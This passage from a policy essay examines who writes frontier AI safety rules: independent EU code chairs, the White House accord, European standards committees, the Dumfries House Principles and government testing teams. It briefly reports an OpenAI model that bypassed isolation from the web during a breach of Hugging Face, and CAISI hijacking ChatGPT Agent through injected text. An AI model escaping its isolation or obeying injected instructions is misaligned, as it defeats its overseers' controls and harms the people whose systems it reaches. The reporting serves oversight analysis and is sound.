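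One fairly easy remedy is to publish a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one redline in full and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that the company's prose accounts had not fully announced. SB 53 requires a justification for changes to a framework, and the EU code calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy both with a general description. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

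The study's one serious weakness is that no second person coded the documents independently. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, while Anthropic's Claude models did the first coding and all the reliability checks. Two other Claude models agreed well with the final codes on what had changed, but only moderately on whether a company had announced it. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced. The results pointed in the same direction when the coder changed, so the finding that companies were quieter about weakenings is more dependable than the exact figure of 64%.

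Anyone can find unannounced changes by comparing two published versions, but outsiders have to do this for twelve companies, each time one of them revises its text. The developer already knows what it changed and could list the changes in an afternoon. Zhu does not infer any intent to hide them, and suggests that changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

### The case for starting from developers' text

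The usual argument for letting developers write the first version is that they know what their engineers can do, so their rules will be feasible. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the accord's practices were already in place at the six companies. Deutscher adds that existing safeguards do not always work. The OpenAI model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The accord is limited in what it can achieve because a text based on current practice is feasible partly by repeating what companies were already doing when such incidents happened.

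Developers also draft quickly. The accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in less than ten days, while the EU code took more than nine months from its opening plenary. Speed matters because a rule in this field can be out of date before it takes effect. But nobody outside a small group could comment on the accord, and it took two more months to agree on the first dates.

Supporters can also point out that voluntary text may later become law, as happened with SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed, and warned that without such a law competition might tempt companies to cut back on them. Such a law benefits developers that keep their commitments, because it stops competitors from gaining an advantage by dropping theirs.

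Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considers voluntary commitments by leading developers a positive step towards self-regulation, but says they leave other questions unanswered.

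### What critics think the first version settles

The first draft influences which risks the rules cover. In the EU, independent experts put discrimination on the compulsory list, and companies had to campaign to move it off. In the United States, developers' frameworks focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control from the start. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in similar terms, and the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. No company had to lobby to remove discrimination or fabricated intimate images from either text, so there is no lobbying paper to find. Researchers using the methods that traced influence on the EU code would miss almost all of this influence.

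There are legitimate reasons for the narrow focus. Other laws deal with discrimination, and a company may be better at preventing a weapons catastrophe if it doesn't also have many other duties. Wiener also chose to concentrate on catastrophic risk in SB 1047, before any company had drafted a law for him. The critics' point is stronger for the accord, because a later statute that codified "these steps" would start from the companies' list.

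The first draft also influences who does the checking. Under the accord, a company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Neither the public nor the government has a right to see the report. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and that would be a problem even if there were plenty of competent auditors. Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other", but a company that cannot see a rival's audit has little information with which to police that rival.

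Robin Jia, a computer scientist, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Both objections concern incentives, and better technical advice would not answer them.

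Industry may yet write more of the rules. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Ramzanali and Lenhart's objection to Hassabis's proposal would apply to this organisation too, since there is no body of AI law behind it.

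### Developers did not want the same text

AI developers were divided in these cases, so they do not fit the account of one industry writing its own rules. Anthropic came to favor SB 1047 and Elon Musk publicly supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whereas OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Even at the accord's signing, Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

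Such disagreements can help officials, who by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning learn most from advisers whose interests conflict. A developer that already runs an expensive test has an incentive to say that its rivals could run it too. But a single text for everyone to sign tends to hide these differences. Zuckerberg described his as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", and such a text can require no more than the least willing signatory will accept.

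Officials who use developers' text as a template could instead base their rules on the strictest practice that any developer already follows. Anthropic's redlines show that a developer can mark every change to its framework. If officials made that the standard, xAI, which published nothing about its four revisions, would have to explain why it can't do the same.

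## Does it matter who chairs the drafting?

One way to stop developers from writing the first version is to assign it to people who don't work for them. The EU did this with its code, yet the text still shifted towards industry's position on discrimination and copyright. How much an independent chair can achieve depends on which decisions the chair can make and what a developer loses by withdrawing.

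### What a chair controls

The chairs of the EU code wrote its text as well as running its meetings. The European AI Office made them responsible for summarising other people's submissions, setting agendas, leading discussions and producing each draft.

Anyone who dislikes the first wording has to argue for a change, as the dispute over discrimination showed. The agenda also matters, because people make few good arguments about a subject that gets no meeting time.

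A chair also decides what kind of question an objection raises. For example, the chair could treat the complaint about checking third-party datasets as an engineering problem, which favours whoever has figures on the hours involved, or as a legal dispute, which authors' lawyers can argue just as well. If participants don't vote, the chair interprets several hundred comments and decides what goes into the next draft.

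Even so, the AI Office limited what the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs could decide. It planned to propose the list of systemic risks itself and have a working group refine it. It also instructed that the final code "should reflect the different submissions as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly, which made the chairs' task closer to mediating than to writing the best rule they could think of.

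The chairs had no say over the rewards for signing either. In its questions and answers on the final code, the European Commission promised that, until enforcement began in August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately.

### How the AI Office chose the thirteen

Candidates had less than four weeks to apply, from 30 July to 25 August 2024, during the European summer holidays.

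| Subject | Rule in the call | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Academics and other independent experts, living anywhere | How recently a candidate could have worked for a developer |
| Expertise | Knowledge of at least one working group's subject, shown by publications, posts, awards or similar | Whether candidates needed experience of testing frontier models |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial or other interest that could affect independence, and a declaration of direct and indirect interests | Whether the public would see the declarations, which the AI Office said it "might" publish |
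| Pay | None | Who would cover the time |
| Time | Weekly work with intensive periods, September 2024 to April 2025 | What would happen if drafting overran, as it did, until July |

The AI Office announced its choices on 30 September, the day of the opening plenary. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, highlighted Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford, and Rishi Bommasani, who studies AI models there. Others included the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert. As a group they knew the published science and the law about as well as anyone, but they could learn the results of companies' unpublished tests only by asking.

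The objections on record concerned the procedure. A week before the Commission announced the chairs, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, members of the European Parliament from the centre-right, liberal and green groups, asked it how it was selecting them and how they could produce an adequate code in so little time. The Commission had not yet published the names, so the members could hardly have objected to a particular chair. It had still not answered them when it did publish the names. *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments.

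The chairs have written little about the job. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes Bengio and Oliver, who called the code a "unique opportunity for the EU" after the first draft. They argued that developers, most of them from outside Europe, would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks they were "uniquely placed to address". This is a sensible division of labour, in which developers know how to reduce a risk and someone else decides which risks they must reduce. But Bengio and Oliver wrote this before the code made addressing discrimination optional. The chairs' duty of confidentiality lasts until July 2030, so they may not explain the later changes until then.

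### Three other ways to hold the pen

| | EU code | High-Level Expert Group | JTC 21 | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Thirteen independent experts | Members, including company staff | Volunteer experts, many of them from companies | A foundation, by one account |
| What they knew | Published science and law, plus what developers told them | Company research, law, ethics, consumer protection | Engineering and how standards work | What company leaders and others said in private talks |
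| What they could demand from developers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Visible result | Detailed duties, some of them weakened | Seven broad requirements, no red lines | Detailed standards, running late | Ten broad principles |

None of these drafters could make a developer hand over test results. They differed in how well they could judge what developers chose to tell them, and in whether the developers' own staff did the writing.

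#### The 2018 expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy. Members included people from companies such as Google and IBM, universities, the consumer federation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had been president of Nokia.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described the drafting in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä asked him whether they could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry members and others then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published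 guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

This is one disappointed participant's account, but it fits the published text, and it shows how a chair can influence wording with a single polite question. The group had technical knowledge, since Google's member, Jakob Uszkoreit, was one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But whether a state should score its citizens is a political question, and an engineer's answer to it carries no special weight.

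The loss was also temporary. In June 2019 the same 52 people recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited social scoring. Legislators can still adopt a strict rule that an advisory text drops, but they have to find the argument for it elsewhere.

#### The standards committee

JTC 21 is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. It writes the detailed standards that high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, can follow under the AI Act. It has no role in the EU code for frontier models. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies.

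The committee does not publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people described as taking part.

| Affiliation | People | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. They also said the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the count had missed at least a quarter of them.

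The European Commission gave a different figure in February 2026. It told the European Ombudsman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The disagreement may come from how consultants are counted. If they described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample would also have a majority outside the corporations, 89 of 143. A consultant may be independent or may be speaking for a client, and members do not have to say which. The LinkedIn search could also overrepresent consultants, because people who sell advice have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership. National committees that publish their members give firmer evidence. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives corporate shares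 of 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the writing. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and they take part through national standards bodies that charge membership fees. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and all turned out to have the same line manager. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, those seven people supplied about as much information as one, but in a committee that works by consensus they still looked like broad agreement.

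The EU pays some of the other side's costs. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, though the money has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI. Such organisations have no vote on the final standards, but they can hold influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management.

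The clearest test of industry's influence was ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. According to a member of both committees, large American companies pushed hard to have it adopted for the AI Act. The Commission found it unsuitable because "risk" in that standard means risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

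A company employee led the drafting, but the company text still failed because the Commission, an outside reader, could reject it. The Commission had enough staff to check the drafts. Seven officials were registered as observers in the committee, and about a dozen reviewed every draft standard in February 2025. However, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 took up more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of delaying on purpose but offered no proof. The EU has since postponed the duties these standards were meant to support.

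Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee's secrecy and balance, separately from its complaint about the consultants on the EU code. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the standards undergo meaningful review before approval (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. She ruled only on the Commission's conduct and did not decide whether the committee is balanced.

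#### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles invited AI executives and others to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed and published ten principles on 4 December.

Sources differ on who drafted the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, credits the Ditchley Foundation. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation describes its role as facilitating and lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors.

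It is also doubtful that any developer signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, but the foundation does not. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the document has no list of signatories. George Osborne of OpenAI said only that he "welcomed" the principles, and that statement commits his company to very little.

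The principles cover more subjects than the White House accord but require less. They call for AI to serve the environment as well as people, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for "prudence at the frontier". The accord's four commitments address neither of the first two subjects. But the accord commits companies to hiring an outside auditor, whereas the foundation states that its principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

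A host with no stake in the industry probably helped broaden the list of subjects. The host couldn't make companies accept duties, and its text didn't impose any. That may be why Microsoft and Amazon contributed here after staying out of the accord. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell which points the companies won.

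### Did independence protect the EU code?

In the first draft, independent chairs included duties on discrimination, outside evaluation and third-party data that developers would probably not have proposed themselves. The chairs also explained many of their changes in writing, which neither the accord nor the Dumfries House Principles did, and they held firm on outside evaluation.

Independence did less to keep other duties in the text. A variation on the earlier bargaining example helps explain why. Suppose a chair wants a strictness of 0.6, a company wants 0.2, and the company can refuse to sign. If refusing would leave it with duties as heavy as a rule of 0.5, it will sign anything up to 0.5. But suppose it expects the Commission to be lenient with companies that don't sign, making refusal only as bad as a rule of 0.3. A chair who needs the signature then can't go above 0.3.

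A company employee chairing the drafting would propose 0.2 in both cases, so the independent chair is worth having. The gain is 0.3 in the first case but only 0.1 in the second. That difference depends on how the Commission would treat a company that refuses, not on the chair's character or knowledge.

The critics seem to have understood this. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the members of the European Parliament who protested about the third draft wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. The chairs had written the draft, but she could have told developers what would happen if they didn't sign.

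The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can rerun the drafting with a different chair. Developers may also have persuaded the chairs on some points, and moving towards industry's position in those cases was not a failure, since workshops with developers are useful only if the chairs are willing to change the draft in response.

### Independence or current knowledge?

The Ombudsman asked whether JTC 21 could adopt the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules would exclude anyone working for an AI provider and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise".

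That is true of JTC 21, where the people who supply the expertise also write the standards. The EU code separated the two jobs. Its conflict rule applied to the chairs, while developers' staff could still explain their objections in the workshops. A strict conflict rule for the people drafting the text therefore excludes little expertise, provided they understand the subject well enough to question what the developers say.

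In the earlier example of setting a threshold, even fairly rough independent estimates were better than a biased developer's advice. A professor who is a year behind the leading companies could probably make estimates that good on many questions about measurement. Outside knowledge barely helps with some other questions. For example, the chairs could not have learned from reading how company lawyers would react to sharing internal safety reports.

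Someone who recently left a developer would know, but such people often own shares in their former employer, which would fall under the call's rule on financial interests. They may also have signed confidentiality agreements. Waiting a few years solves part of the problem but makes their knowledge less useful.

The call had no rule about what jobs chairs could take afterwards, either. An expert who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, and developers are among the main employers in this field. Cuéllar's move to Anthropic after he helped lead California's working group doesn't show that he favoured the company earlier, but a waiting period would have removed that doubt.

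People who are both independent and up to date are scarce, and the same ones turn up repeatedly. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Daniel Privitera, one of his vice-chairs on the code, was a lead writer of its first edition. Bommasani helped write the California working group's report. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, later wrote the guide to SB 53. They are well qualified, but any blind spot they share could end up in both the European and Californian texts, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had reached it separately.

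Other requirements shrink the pool further. An opinion article in Euronews (2024) warned that many leading AI safety experts live outside the EU, while appointments there usually have to balance countries and genders. The AI Office could appoint Americans and Canadians to work on the code because its call set no nationality requirement. The European Commission (2025) set stricter rules for the AI Act's scientific panel. Candidates had to be independent of every AI provider, and the panel was to have one to three nationals of each member state, as far as suitable candidates existed.

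Not paying the drafters also limits who can do the job, but that is easier to fix. A professor with a secure salary can spend ten months drafting without pay. So can someone whose think tank lends their time, though the think tank's funders are then paying for part of the code. An independent engineer who lives on contracts would have had to turn the job down. Paying thirteen part-time drafters would have cost little compared with what large technology companies spend on lobbying in Brussels.

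## Can government technical staff check developers' claims?

When a developer says a test is infeasible, an independent chair can only ask for details, but a government team with its own engineers and computers can try to run the test if it has the model. Britain, the EU and the United States have each set up such a team, with very different powers.

### Three government teams

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), says the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million,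 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The EU AI Office is a regulator whose technical staff work alongside lawyers and economists. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. The panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can respond by evaluating the model. Panel members have other jobs, so they add expertise but few hours of testing.

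The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The EU and US figures below are rougher than the British ones, and some are older.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 | A small team within NIST |
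| Money | £66 million a year | About €9 million for outside technical help, tendered in 2025 | About $10 million set aside for its predecessor in 2024 |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff | EU contract scale, from roughly €4,000 a month before allowances | Main federal scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Legal power, enforceable since August 2026 | Voluntary agreements |
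| Part in writing rules | Evidence and advice | Organised the EU code and enforces the Act | Guidelines and tests, no binding rules |

Britain's AI Security Institute pays its most senior researchers up to £145,000, according to its job advertisement *Expression of Interest*. Only £74,605 of that is base pay, and the rest is a technical allowance. At the exchange rate of October 2026, £145,000 was worth about $195,000, almost exactly the federal salary ceiling in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised American research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares.

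Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower pay. Nationality rules may also affect hiring. The UK institute can consider applicants from any country, while the EU normally limits contract staff positions to citizens of its member states, which excludes most people who have worked on frontier models in San Francisco or London.

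The AI Security Institute is the best-staffed of the three teams but has the least formal power over rules. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a looser role, in which the institute's findings inform policy and its daily contacts with companies. The AI Office can demand access to a model, even to its source code, but has fewer people able to use that access well. It may appoint outside experts to do an evaluation, which is presumably why it put the €9 million out to tender.

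### Checking one claim

A hypothetical dispute shows what government staff would need to check a developer's claim. Suppose a draft code requires a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its new model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at a simulated cyberattack. The developer would need to run 299 attempts without a success, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would have slightly less than a 5% chance of failing all 299. The developer says the test is infeasible because each attempt lasts ten hours, so the whole test would take about 125 days.

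Staff who have the model can run a few attempts and confirm that each takes ten hours. They may also notice that the attempts are independent, so 30 copies of the model running in parallel would finish in 100 hours, or just over four days. The developer calculated correctly, but its conclusion applied only to someone running one copy at a time.

#### Model access

To check a claim that a model cannot attack a network, the staff need a version without its usual refusals, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do it. To check that the safeguards work, they need the version that customers will use. A developer that offers only one of these versions limits which of its claims anyone can check.

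#### Computing power

If each attempt costs £200 in computing, the full test costs about £60,000. A team that can afford only 30 attempts and sees no successes can rule out success rates above about 9.5%, which is little help in checking a 1% limit.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that cheap tests may underestimate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Letting the model work ten times longer on each attempt would raise the cost of one test of one model to about £600,000, nearly 1% of the institute's yearly funding. The test would also take thirty copies of the model about 42 days. The developer's complaint therefore becomes more reasonable as the test becomes more informative, and a drafter would have to decide how much delay to accept for more certainty.

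#### Time

Companies usually want to release a model soon after it is ready, which leaves testers little time. When the British and American institutes published their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. A legal right of access would not fix this unless the law also let officials delay a release until they had finished testing.

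#### The right to publish

If the staff can't publish, the people drafting the code have to take the staff's word instead of the developer's. This is an improvement, since the staff don't profit from a weaker rule, but authors, charities and rival companies still can't challenge the result. EU law requires officials to protect confidential information, and full test details might help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Publishing the key finding here, that the test takes four days on thirty copies, would do neither.

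Government technical staff would still be unable to check some parts of a feasibility claim. They can measure how long a test takes, but they can't easily measure what a developer loses by running it in the last week before a launch.

### Has government testing ever changed a rule?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which tests by any of the three teams changed the wording of a safety code for frontier models, or in which a team publicly refuted a developer's objection to a proposed rule. The clearest case of staff advice determining what a text says is the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001. That decision required officials to read a standard closely, not test a model.

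Government testing has changed products. In September 2025 OpenAI and NIST reported that CAISI staff had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The system's other protections seemed at first to make the flaws harmless. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A code drafter would want this kind of check, because the argument that the flaws were harmless was plausible, and an outsider reading the documentation would probably have accepted it.

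Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found such vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also found that safeguards had improved. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of the newer of two models released six months apart. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) likewise credits the institute with identifying a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models.

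A drafter could reasonably use these findings to reject any clause that treats a model as safe because it has safeguards. They are less useful for judging whether a particular company's claim about a particular model is true. The developers most in need of correction may also learn of a flaw privately, fix it and keep making the same general claims to legislators.

CAISI has been more outspoken about a foreign developer. Its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so CAISI could run them without the company's permission and without risking loss of access. American officials also had a political reason to publicise a Chinese rival's weaknesses, so the evaluation doesn't show how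 openly CAISI would criticise OpenAI or Google.

### Who can take the access away?

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. By Kelly's count, this was the second time that month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

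Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported from British press accounts that the White House reversed its decision in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. They point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and that only legislation could change this. Even a British law might not have helped much, because an American developer facing a request from Washington and a conflicting order from London would probably have obeyed its own government.

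Losing access for 17 days matters a lot when the models are already on sale. A team that depends on companies' goodwill for access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had.

American testers' access to models is less voluntary than the agreements suggest. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 and a limit on an OpenAI release that the White House had reportedly pressed for. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. A company that has seen this may find it wise to cooperate with CAISI's testers. But the government's leverage then depends on what the president wants at the time, and no public record shows whether test results affected the outcome.

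### Where the staff come from, and what they may look at

The teams recruit from the companies they check. The AI Security Institute says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, a post she held until September 2026. She gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

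Government technical staff who used to work for AI developers have the practical skill that rule-writers usually lack. They also bring their former employers' habits of thought, and some may hope to go back. A waiting period before they could return would help, but it would also make the jobs less attractive to people who already take a pay cut. A more useful safeguard may be to publish test methods, so that readers can check the work for bias instead of guessing from the staff's job history.

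Politicians can also narrow what the staff examine. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US government took "safety" out of its institute's name and directed it towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These are among the dangers that developers' frameworks emphasise. If a developer told officials that discrimination by its model was too slight to count as a systemic risk, neither team would be well placed to contradict it.

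Legislators don't always get quick answers from the testers either. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had offered to meet on a date when members would be away, and wrote that this was not how it expected public institutions to work with Parliament. The offer may have been a scheduling mistake, but legislators have few ways other than meetings to find out whether the institute is doing its job, because it tests models under confidential agreements and its reports leave out much of what it knows.

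### Outside evaluators

Private and non-profit evaluators could do some of the checking. Demand for them is growing quickly. The companies in the White House accord must hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to do the same, and California will start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note. The EU code also requires independent evaluators in many cases.

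Few organisations have the experience to check developers' claims, and those with it have close links to developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a resulting dispute over METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigated the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research.

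METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

The critics combine two complaints that need different remedies and can hardly both be true of the same result. If evaluators are too close to the companies, they may be too lenient, and disclosure or a bar on certain relationships would help. If they share a movement's fear of AI, they may be too strict, and the remedy is a second evaluator with different views. Publishing the tests would let others check for either problem.

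Large consulting firms could add to the supply of expertise. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and omit other matters, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He has an interest in selling broader tests, but the omission would be serious for a safety code. Consultancies also have commercial ties to developers, as the contractors for the EU code did.

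Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals have the knowledge to do this and some opposed interests. But they would also see one another's secrets, and their interests might align on how strict the rules should be. Some observers thought fierce competition made the idea unlikely to work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help new evaluators get started. Other governments' testers and independent evaluators already use its free testing software, Inspect, so a new firm would not have to build its own. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, though a flaw in it could affect every firm that uses it. The institute could also help set requirements for testing in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could certify firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite figures of 12,500 jobs and more than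 £1 billion a year for Britain's AI assurance sector, but only a few teams in that sector can test an unreleased frontier model.

### Would a regulator defer to the companies anyway?

Ball argued in April 2025, before he joined OpenAI, that a central AI regulator would find it hard not to defer to the firms it regulated. In a complex technical field, those firms know far more than the regulator does, and officials can adopt their point of view through ordinary contact, without corruption. He also expected other lobbies, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, to use the regulator, perhaps by asking for rules that protected their jobs from AI. He thought legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

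He added three practical objections. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and overseeing AI will probably require using it. Congress may underfund an agency even when both parties support its work, as he thought it had done with the bureau that enforces export controls on chips. And companies may not trust a regulator with commercial secrets that it could later use against them.

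Ball does not list hiring among the problems unique to government. In a footnote, he accepts that the British and American institutes had by most accounts recruited capable experts despite the obstacles. This weakens his first argument, because officials who can run their own tests have less need to defer to developers.

His alternative is for a government commission to license several private regulators, each with technical credibility and proven independence from industry. A developer could choose to join one, meet its published standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, membership would protect it from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The regulator could withdraw this protection, and the commission could revoke the licence of any regulator that ignored violations.

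Competition should make the private bodies quicker and less bureaucratic than a single agency. But developers choose their regulator, so a body that wants members has a reason to be lenient. To notice this, the commission needs staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one. The expertise asymmetry then reappears between the commission and the private bodies, though the commission might need fewer staff because it would not test every model.

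The incentive to join also relies on the threat of lawsuits, which Ball considers a poor way to govern frontier AI. Developers would join to gain protection from being sued, so few would have a reason to opt in if courts rarely held them liable for misuse. Ball expected philanthropists to fund the private bodies generously, but the dispute over METR suggests that such money raises questions about independence.

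Critics have responded more directly to a related proposal, Hassabis's AI regulator modelled on FINRA, than to Ball's. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who accepts self-regulation as a small part of a wider system but "not a substitute for it". The campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with a government agency supervising it. These objections apply less to Ball's plan because it has a supervising commission and requires independence from industry. But it would still lack a body of law like the one FINRA enforces, because each private regulator would write its own standards.

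Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, and also handle competition and data protection, since AI companies depend on markets that Congress never properly regulated. This wide remit would give the agency some independence from frontier developers, because they would be only some of the firms it dealt with. But it would also expose the agency to all the other lobbies that worry Ball.

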